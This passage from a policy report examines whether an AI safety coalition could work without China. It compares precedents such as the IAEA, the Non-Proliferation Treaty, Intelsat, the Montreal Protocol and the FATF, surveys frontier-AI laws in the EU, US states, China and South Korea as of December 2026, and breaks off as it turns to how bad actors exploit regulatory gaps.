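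These few cases suggest that China's compliance depends a lot on what it would gain by cheating and on whether outsiders can detect it. CFC-11 gave China no strategic advantage and foreigners could measure it without China's permission, whereas stolen trade secrets were valuable and China could deny the theft. A secret training run would be more like the theft. The record is therefore a good reason to refuse an agreement that relies on trust, but not to refuse every agreement with China.

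A more ordinary problem is that even if China formally joined, the scientists who understand its models might not be able to attend. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

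This is fairly easy to fix for meetings. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and the organisation could also meet in a country that both sides can visit. Inspectors, however, have to go to the data centres, so either government could stop an inspection by refusing a visa. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring its members to issue long-term visas to inspectors in advance, and an AI agreement would need something similar.

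Premise 4 is the weakest of the four if the organisation has a broad mandate, because China would then have many decisions to block or bargain over. It is easier to defend if the organisation has one narrow job and a rule that stays in force during a deadlock.

### A narrow agreement beside a wider coalition

That points to a design with two parts. The United States and China would make a narrow agreement on the dangers that neither can handle alone. A coalition without China would write standards, test models and share results. The incident channel could grow into the narrow agreement, and the existing network of safety institutes could become the core of the coalition. Scher and colleagues also plan to reach their full agreement in stages, so a modest start wouldn't rule out a stronger limit later.

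How many premises this needs depends on what the narrow agreement covers. An agreement that covers only incident warnings sets no limit on development, so premise 1 doesn't matter. It still needs China to be willing to report incidents (a modest form of premise 2) and some way to detect when China doesn't. Victims of a large cyberattack would often notice it, but a loss of control inside a laboratory could stay secret. Premise 4 is mostly unnecessary, because China has no vote in the coalition.

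If the two countries also agreed to limit training, premises 1, 2 and 3 would again apply in full, and premise 4 would apply in the form of a risk of deadlock between two governments. The coalition would be useful because its members make most of the world's advanced chips and could withhold them from a third country that tried to overtake both powers. Washington and Beijing would need to consult the members early, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have little reason to enforce a limit settled without them.

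The design also needs China to keep working with Washington while the coalition excludes it. On 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains by objecting to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). In September, the ministry had told reporters that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, but that it was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

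So far Beijing has complained about exclusive groups but has not ended the bilateral talks over them. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Mao's remarks, despite the supply-chain agreement and the new chip controls. China would probably tolerate a safety coalition more easily than either of those measures, as long as the coalition stayed separate from them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a shared written definition of an AI incident would be a realistic next step.

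## Earlier international bodies that began without a major power

Governments have set up international bodies without a major power before, to deal with nuclear energy, communications satellites, the ozone layer and money laundering. Several proposals for AI copy one of these bodies. For each body, this section describes which power was missing, what the members did in the meantime, what was lost through its absence, and what brought it in or kept it out.

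### The atomic energy agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international bank for peaceful uses. He said the Soviet Union would have to be one of the donors. The Soviet government first wanted an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that the plan would spread weapon-grade material. An American official had to tell the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov was better informed than Dulles was.

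On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet government that it would create the International Atomic Energy Agency even without Soviet participation. There seemed little point in putting American nuclear material into a bank without Soviet material, so by November American diplomats were talking instead about a clearing house that would handle requests without storing any material. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* recounts that in early 1955 the United States began negotiating a statute with seven other countries, most of them uranium producers. They planned to agree on the text and found the agency before inviting other countries to join.

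The Soviet Union joined the talks on 18 July 1955, 19 months after Eisenhower's speech, and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. It may have changed course because its refusal was no longer preventing the agency's creation. Stalin's death in 1953 probably mattered too, since Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) records that the Americans had also told Moscow its participation would always be welcome, and that they later sent it the draft.

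Other governments complained at the UN that they had too little say, so the eight founders dropped their plan to finish the text alone and brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The larger group accepted a Soviet proposal that required the agency to refer security questions to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But it kept the structure of the original draft, and 81 countries approved the statute unanimously in October 1956.

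The Soviet Union was a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but for several years it resisted safeguards, the accounting and inspections that detect diversion of nuclear material. The agency's Board of Governors held 25 meetings just on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. Western members could outvote the Soviet bloc, though, and the board approved a basic system for research reactors in 1961. The Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1963, after about six years and the Cuban missile crisis, and the two superpowers led the agency together for most of the next two decades. This offers some reassurance that China would not paralyse an AI organisation, provided the organisation decides by majority vote.

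The bank failed for a different reason. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 but delivered almost none of it, because many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, under American safeguards. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, which left the agency with little to supply.

### China, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistan

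The Soviet Union had wanted China in the atomic talks as well, but in 1954 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles refused to attend any conference that treated Beijing as a power with special responsibility for peace. The government in Taiwan held China's seat at the IAEA until December 1971, and Beijing did not apply to join until 1983.

China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty even longer. The treaty, in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and commits all other members to do without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. It also forbids the five to help anyone else get them. In the 1970s Beijing considered the treaty a conspiracy by the two superpowers, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* by CGTN, China's state broadcaster.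 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country joined in March 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

During those years China probably helped Pakistan to build a bomb. The evidence comes from several places, and none of it is complete:

- Burr (2013), in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, published American intelligence reports with long passages blacked out. They describe China's verbal consent in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, and a conditional commitment in 1976 to provide weapons technology. They raise only the possibility that China handed over a fairly complete weapon design.
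- A State Department report from 1983, quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), was firmer about help with producing fissile material (the explosive core of a bomb) than about help with design.
- Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's programme, stated that China supplied a basic design and enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs in 1982, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*. Khan also sold nuclear technology abroad, so he had a reason to spread the blame.
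- Weapon-design documents that Pakistan had supplied to Libya included material in Chinese, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show That, For Over Fifteen Years, Beijing Rebuffed U.S. Queries* (2004) reports.

The Libyan documents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, although they do not show who in China approved the transfer. In 2004 the National Security Archive still called the extent of official Chinese help "conjectural", and Chinese officials had answered American questions with denials and evasions for years. Khan's statement and the intelligence reports, which became public later, make some help likely but leave its scale uncertain.

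China broke no treaty by helping Pakistan before 1992, because it had not joined one that forbade it. Membership might not have stopped it. In 1995, three years after joining, China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets, which centrifuges use to enrich uranium, without international safeguards. The United States decided against sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By 1997 the Clinton administration was willing to certify that China's policies had improved. Joining the treaty looks like one step in a slow change.

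Isolation did much to bring China into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Premier Li Peng announced the decision to join in August 1991, during a visit to Beijing by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first leader of a major democracy to visit since the massacre of protesters in 1989. The United States and Japan had lobbied for China to join. France, the only other recognised nuclear power still outside the treaty, had announced earlier that year that it would sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. About 135 other countries had already signed. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, see China's signing as part of its effort to repair its image after 1989.

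Similar pressure worked again in 1996, when China stopped nuclear testing and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The other four nuclear powers had already stopped testing, China's Central Asian neighbours were protesting, and Japan had frozen part of its aid. Gill and Medeiros call this the first time China accepted verifiable multilateral limits on its own weapons capabilities. China has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States.

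The terms of entry matter as well as the pressure to join. China could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep its nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan could join only by giving theirs up, and all three have stayed out.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In August 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, an organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. The Soviet Union was free to join but had little reason to. Each member's votes depended on its investment, which depended on how much it was expected to use the system. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and began with about 61% of the votes. The Soviet Union had too little international traffic to get more than a small share.

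Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, on 6 April 1965, and the Soviet Union launched its first successful Molniya communications satellite 17 days later. In November 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other communist countries signed the agreement that created Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote.

Intelsat managed well without the Soviet Union. By July 1969 its network covered most of the world, in time to carry television pictures of the first Moon landing. The dominance of Comsat, the American company that managed the network, caused more trouble than the Soviet absence. American allies wanted more control, and the permanent agreement of 1971 limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

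The split did little harm beyond some duplication, because neither network made the other's satellites work worse. The two superpowers could also connect their systems when they needed to. In September 1971 they agreed to put their emergency hotline on satellites, with one link through Intelsat and another through a Soviet system. China joined Intelsat in 1977, seven years before it launched its own communications satellite, and the Soviet Union did not join until 1991.

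WAICO, which so far offers mainly training and development projects, could exist beside an American-led forum in the same way. The comparison doesn't hold for weakest-link tasks, where the result depends on whichever participant does least.

### The Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs per person but wanted to supply refrigerators to more than a billion people, and CFCs were the cheap way to do it. If they had used CFCs for this, they could have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

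The protocol gave outsiders several reasons to join. Article 4 restricted trade with them in stages:

1. From January 1990, members banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members.
2. From January 1993, they also banned exports of those chemicals to non-members.
3. In 1993 they extended the import ban to listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.
4. They considered a ban on goods made *with* CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible.

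A country that followed the rules without joining could ask for an exemption. Developing countries that used little could delay their cuts by ten years.

China and India still wanted money for the switch to other chemicals. In June 1990 the members created a fund, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The fund and the trade limits began at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say how much each influenced these decisions. But China had known about the trade limits since 1987 and joined within a year of the offer of money, which suggests that the money was an important reason. China's absence lasted under four years and did little damage.

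The protocol also has an unusually quick way to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limit binds every member about six months after the official notice, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which countries must ratify. In 1987, the industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

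### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members, without Russia or China, and published 40 recommendations the following year. The recommendations are not a treaty, but members review one another's laws and, increasingly, their enforcement.

In June 2000 the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, most of them outside the organisation. It asked banks in member countries to take special care when doing business with them, and threatened stronger measures against the listed countries and territories if they did not change. Russia, which was on the list, passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in October 2002 and became a member in June 2003. China was never listed. It became an observer in 2005, put its own law into effect in January 2007 and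 joined that June.

No one knows how much dirty money moved because the two countries were not members. Member countries were also partly at fault. In 1999, investigators found that about $7 billion from Russia had passed through accounts at the Bank of New York in the United States, a founding member.

The FATF's lists work because a country that wants to trade in dollars or euros depends on banks in FATF member countries, and those banks can make its business slow and expensive. Iran and North Korea were already largely cut off from those banks, and they have spent years on the strictest list without complying.

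### The cases compared

| Body | Missing power | Members' work meanwhile | Cost of the absence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Soviet Union, 19 months, before the agency existed | Drafted most of the statute | A smaller plan for nuclear material | The founders went ahead, and relations thawed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | China, 22 years | Bound most other states | Probably some help to Pakistan's bomb | Isolation, lobbying and favourable terms |
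| Intelsat | Soviet Union, 27 years | Built a near-global network | Some duplication | Little until the end of the Cold War |
| Montreal Protocol | China, under 4 years | Began to cut CFCs and limit trade | Small, because China joined early | A fund and trade limits |
| FATF | Russia, 14 years, and China, 18 years | Wrote standards, reviewed members, listed outsiders | Hard to measure | Russia's listing, and new laws in both countries |

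Outsiders usually joined sooner when they needed something the members had. China needed money and substitutes for CFCs, and Russia needed access to foreign banks. Outsiders that didn't depend on the members' technology either built their own system, as the Soviet Union did with satellites, or joined on terms that protected what they already had. For example, the IAEA's statute required safeguards only for countries that received the agency's help or requested safeguards, so the Soviet Union could join without opening its own plants to inspectors.

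### Where AI differs

The bomb design that turned up in Libya is the closest parallel in these cases to an open-weight model. Once Pakistan had the design, China could not control the copies. But a design is useless without fissile material, and Libya never made a bomb. Someone who downloads a model is closer to having the equivalent of both, since they need only enough chips to run it. Trade limits and lists can discourage further releases but cannot undo a release that has already happened. The ban that Trager and colleagues proposed on importing goods made with uncertified AI resembles the fourth step of the Montreal trade limits, which the members abandoned as not feasible.

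Inspectors would also have trouble deciding what to count. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and the physics behind that figure does not change, but the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Belfield still finds the nuclear comparison attractive because training a frontier model requires huge, visible and expensive sites. He accepts that the comparison would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many places. At present, smuggling makes even the number of chips hard to count accurately.

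China's position in AI is much closer to the Soviet Union's in 1954 than to China's own in 1987, because it needs little from the other side apart from chips. China would also want terms like those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let it keep its nuclear weapons. A limit on AI training would have to bind the two leading powers, and only the nuclear test ban comes close to doing that. The other nuclear powers stopped testing before China did, so perhaps the leader in AI would have to pause first. Pausing with a lead of four to eight months would be much riskier than stopping tests was for countries that already had large nuclear arsenals.

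The worst problem is how long China could take to join. The shortest absence in the table, 19 months, is more than twice the longest current estimate of China's lag in AI. A coalition that hoped to attract China as the treaty on nuclear weapons did could wait through many generations of AI models. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, because AI chips spread and the bottlenecks in their production ease.

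### What a coalition could still copy

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were right to start drafting its rules without the Soviet Union and to leave the text open to changes. They kept most of the structure they had planned, and the Soviet Union had a say before the rules were final. The same approach would work for AI standards or incident reports, where a draft is useful even if China never signs it. It would help much less with a limit on AI development, which needs China's agreement.

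The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is worth copying because AI advances quickly. A coalition could agree once on what to measure and then change the thresholds by vote, without a new treaty each time. The Protocol's six months' notice would be too long, though, because the American lead in AI is itself about six months.

Lists like the FATF's would work well on countries that host data centres and depend on imported chips. The coalition could name those that let anyone rent computing power without checks, and its companies could then be more cautious with customers there. Russia's case suggests that even a large country may change its laws to get off such a list if it needs the members enough.

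A coalition needs Taiwan's chip factories, but Beijing might refuse to join any body in which Taiwan has a seat. The IAEA has already faced this problem. After 1971 it ended its technical cooperation with Taiwan but kept inspecting the island's nuclear plants, with Beijing's tacit consent. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's factories under the coalition's rules without making Taiwan a member. Taiwan could reasonably object to taking on duties in a body where it had no vote.

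The United States would also have to use the AI organisation it founded. Its 42 nuclear agreements with individual countries took more work away from the IAEA than the Soviet Union's early absence did, although each agreement made sense on its own. Washington could take work away from an AI organisation in the same way if it negotiated access to chips and models country by country.

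## What regulatory fragmentation is, and how far national AI rules differ

Without an international organisation that has binding rules, developers of frontier models must follow only the laws of the places where they work or sell. Those laws differ considerably, but only some of the differences matter for safety.

### Four problems under one name

People use "fragmentation" for at least four things:

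- Rules can differ and still be compatible. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York will give it 72 hours, so a company that reports to both within 72 hours obeys both laws.
- Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking another. The American export order of 12 June blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, while the EU's AI Act lets European officials demand access to a model in order to test it. A company under such an order might have no lawful way to let them in.
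- Governments can duplicate each other's procedures. Once Illinois's new law takes effect, a company could have to report one incident to five offices: one each in California, New York and Brussels, and two in Illinois.
- There can be gaps where no rule applies. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the three states' laws start at 10²⁶.

A company that sells in several places with compatible rules has to meet the strictest of them. Suppose three countries require safety levels of 3, 5 and 8 on some scale. A company that sells in all three must reach 8 and do some extra paperwork because the rules differ, while a company that sells only in the first needs to reach 3. The lowest requirement matters most when the danger depends on the least safe company, as with the release of a model that helps people make weapons. A fourth country with no rule would lower that minimum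 to 0.

Weak minimum requirements are therefore almost as bad as gaps in the rules. Under the California and New York laws, a company that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in annual revenue does not have to publish a risk assessment. Its report on a new model only has to cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

The other three problems mainly raise costs, although costs can affect safety indirectly. Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation, point out that Brazil and the EU add AI incident notices to those already required by cybersecurity and data protection laws. A company could then spend the first days of an emergency filing notices instead of fixing the fault. This is plausible, but they don't measure the delay.

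### The rules for frontier models in December 2026

California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Large parts of the two laws match word for word, based on a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the Senate's amended text. Illinois signed a third law following the same pattern in July 2026.

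| Place | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do before release | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US, federal | Nothing | Nothing (CAISI tests models by agreement) | Nobody | None |
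| California | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and, by the day of release, a summary of risk assessments | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration | Attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
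| Illinois, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as New York (yearly outside audits start in 2028) | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency | Same as New York |
| China | A generative AI service for the public that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register with the regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
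| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria | No separate step, but assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| UK | Nothing | Nothing (AISI tests models by agreement) | Nobody | None |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, and count a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of basic rights. The EU can also designate a smaller model as dangerous, a power that California's legislature considered including in its law but dropped.

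The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ determines which companies must comply. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's database had three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between the two figures, so the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as the state laws' threshold. CSIS concludes that in practice only OpenAI and xAI would fall under the state laws. That probably leaves some companies out, because Epoch can count only models whose training compute it can estimate, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names Anthropic among the companies that must register.

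The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe the EU $600 million for one breach, and the European Commission can also order it to withdraw a model from the European market. California could fine the same company $1 million. South Korea's fine is small enough that even a start-up could easily pay it, and its ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

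China is the only place in the table where a company must pass a regulator's test before launch, but the Cyberspace Administration's test is mostly about what the model writes. Most of the 31 risks listed in the national standard behind it concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or other people's rights. The rules govern services to the public in mainland China, so they don't seem to cover a company that posts a model's weights for foreign users. This may partly explain why Zhipu could release GLM-5.3 with such weak safeguards.

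These differences extend beyond rules for frontier models. Fritz and Giardini coded 11 general AI rulebooks, including some drafts, paragraph by paragraph and found 70 kinds of requirement serving the same international principles. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness, and the EU 15%. To promote fairness, both ban discrimination, but China also requires content moderation, while the EU requires human oversight.

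None of the American laws requires a company to pass a test set by someone else. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its promises, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Transparency may well be a good start, but a law built on what companies already do will not raise that number by much.

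Illinois went further and required an independent audit of whether a company follows its framework. The states also differ in small ways that even specialists find hard to track. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists Illinois's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, while CSIS lists it as 15 days. KPMG is more likely to be right, because CSIS ended its analysis in June, before the governor signed the law.

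### The American dispute over state laws

State legislatures introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The Trump administration wants one light national rule instead, but it has none to offer, and normally only federal law can override state law (known as preemption).

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which a federal scheme would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC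 replied that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Pressure has changed some state rules without a court ruling, though EPIC may be right about the law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026) reports that a letter from the White House effectively killed a Utah bill that would have made companies publish safety plans. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with their own rules regardless. New York's attorney general announced on 17 November a unit to enforce the state's law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

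A federal statute is now more likely than an executive order to settle the matter. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July, with national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its aims is to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas where California, New York and Illinois have acted.

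In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A federal ceiling would spare companies extra rulebooks and duplicate reports, but it would also stop states from closing gaps that Congress had missed. A floor would close gaps in every state at once but leave companies with some of the paperwork. A floor is clearly better for safety, although somebody would have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more models.

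Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) doesn't expect the election to end the patchwork of AI rules, although it could bring a federal standard.

### What the differences cost

The usual complaint about fragmented rules is that they favour big companies, which can afford the lawyers. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* makes this argument, as do Fritz and Giardini. The argument is fair for AI rules in general but weak for the state frontier laws, because their main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue.

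The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from the debate over the EU's AI Act, and were made by organisations with a stake in the outcome. In 2021 the European Commission, which had paid for a supporting study, estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these are between 5% and 9% of the cost of a system that took €170,000 to build. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, largely because it included the cost of setting up a quality management system. Both estimates are forecasts. Neither covers frontier models or compares the cost of following one set of rules with the cost of following several, so they are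 of little use for estimating the cost of fragmentation.

Companies can also respond by leaving a market or delaying products there. Fritz and Giardini cite Meta, which delayed its AI tools in the EU over regulatory concerns, and OpenAI, which left China in 2024. Meta's delay is reasonable evidence, but OpenAI's exit is poor evidence because the company had never officially offered its services in China, and rivalry between the US and Chinese governments explains the decision at least as well as compliance costs do.

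### Why some variety is useful

Separate laws let governments try different approaches. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state then passed a lighter law, which New York borrowed from. Illinois added audits, and the federal drafts now borrow from all three states. CSIS considers this successful experimentation, but so far it has only shown which rules can pass. Nobody can yet tell which rules make models safer, because California's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027 and New York's is due a year later.

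Variety in the rules also protects against a shared mistake. Suppose three regulators each have a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous model. If they judge independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they use the same test and their errors come from that test, the chance is 20%. Three American states and South Korea now use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so all four would miss a dangerous model that was small and efficient enough to fall below it. California must review its definition every year, which helps. The EU's lower threshold and its power to designate smaller models are a better safeguard, but only if someone elsewhere acts on what the EU finds.

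The third argument is that one large market can set rules for everybody, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. It happens when companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to run separate versions, as many did with the EU's data protection law. Dunne expects developers to respond to the rules of California, New York and Illinois in the same way. The argument fits safety testing well, because a company trains a model once and can use the same test results in every country, but it doesn't fit content filters, which a company can easily switch on in one country and off in another.

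CSIS doubts that Europe exported its frontier rules. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold first, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark. Many of the same people then worked on rules in both the US and the EU. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's vetoed bill and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice.

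A large market can influence only companies that want to sell in it. The EU's heaviest duties apply to open-weight models too, but a Chinese developer with no office or customers in Europe has little to lose by ignoring them, and Europeans can still download its model.

### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares centralised and fragmented governance by international organisations. It defines fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that deal with one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. The paper draws on the history of trade and environmental treaties and leaves open which approach is better, which seems right.

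Their first argument for a central body is that it can be powerful. The World Trade Organization became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and its members took decades to agree to cut them. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

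But big organisations are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything it covers fails together. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

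The trade-off most relevant to China is between including more countries and having stronger rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew. Cihon and colleagues expect that a central AI body would also have to either "restrict membership to have teeth" or include everyone under weaker rules. A coalition without China would be choosing stronger rules, at least in principle. OpenAI's voluntary standards would lack both full membership and enforcement.

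In the meantime, Cihon and colleagues suggest watching whether the separate bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. National frontier laws do fairly well on the first two, and direct conflicts are still rare. California and New York will both let a company meet their incident rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if one ever exists. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already have.

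National rules do much worse at avoiding gaps. Britain and the US federal government have no binding rules for frontier models, US state laws exclude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and China tests models mainly on content. Offenders can choose among these gaps, and more coordination between the stricter jurisdictions will not close them.

United Nations University wants compatible rules rather than a single regulator, as do Fritz and Giardini. The university proposes mutual recognition, in which a country accepts another country's safety certificate if it meets shared technical standards. Singapore and the United States have already mapped their voluntary AI frameworks onto each other. Mutual recognition would greatly reduce duplication, but a country that accepts certificates from a place with weak tests would be relying on those tests, so governments would first have to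 agree on a minimum standard for tests.

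## How separate national rules can leave bad actors free

Gaps between national rules matter most when someone is looking for them. A bad actor is a person, firm or state service that would use or release AI harmfully and tries to avoid the rules against it. Some bad actors practise regulatory arbitrage, choosing where to develop, host or sell a system so that weaker rules apply. United Nations University compares this to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. The comparison fits a company looking for lighter obligations, but many criminals don't choose a legal system and instead count on not being caught.

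### Who the bad actors are

Until recently, the likeliest sources of harm were the organisations that built or deployed AI. Generative AI has put the technology within reach of ordinary users and so widened the range of possible bad actors, as Stiefmueller, Leitner and Kwan (2025), in *Protection of AI/ML End Users From ‘Bad Actors’*, point out. National rules affect three groups differently:

- **Criminal users** want a tool for fraud, extortion, hacking or abuse. Most of what they do is already illegal, so a new AI rule adds little unless it makes the tool harder to get or the user easier to find.
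- **Developers who avoid safety duties** have offices, staff and revenue, so a regulator can fine them or close a market to them. They may also be acting legally, if they release a model where no duty applies.
- **State services**, such as intelligence agencies and the hackers who work for them, usually have their own government's permission. Other governments can name them and impose sanctions, but can seldom arrest anyone.

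Some criminals also run businesses. Someone whose website makes fake nude images from people's photographs is a criminal in many countries, but also has customers and suppliers.

Stiefmueller and colleagues add that risk assessments tend to consider a system's intended use. A developer can assess that use honestly and still miss what a bad actor will do with the system, so systems need monitoring after release even where developers have a strict duty to assess risks.

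### Four ways round a national rule

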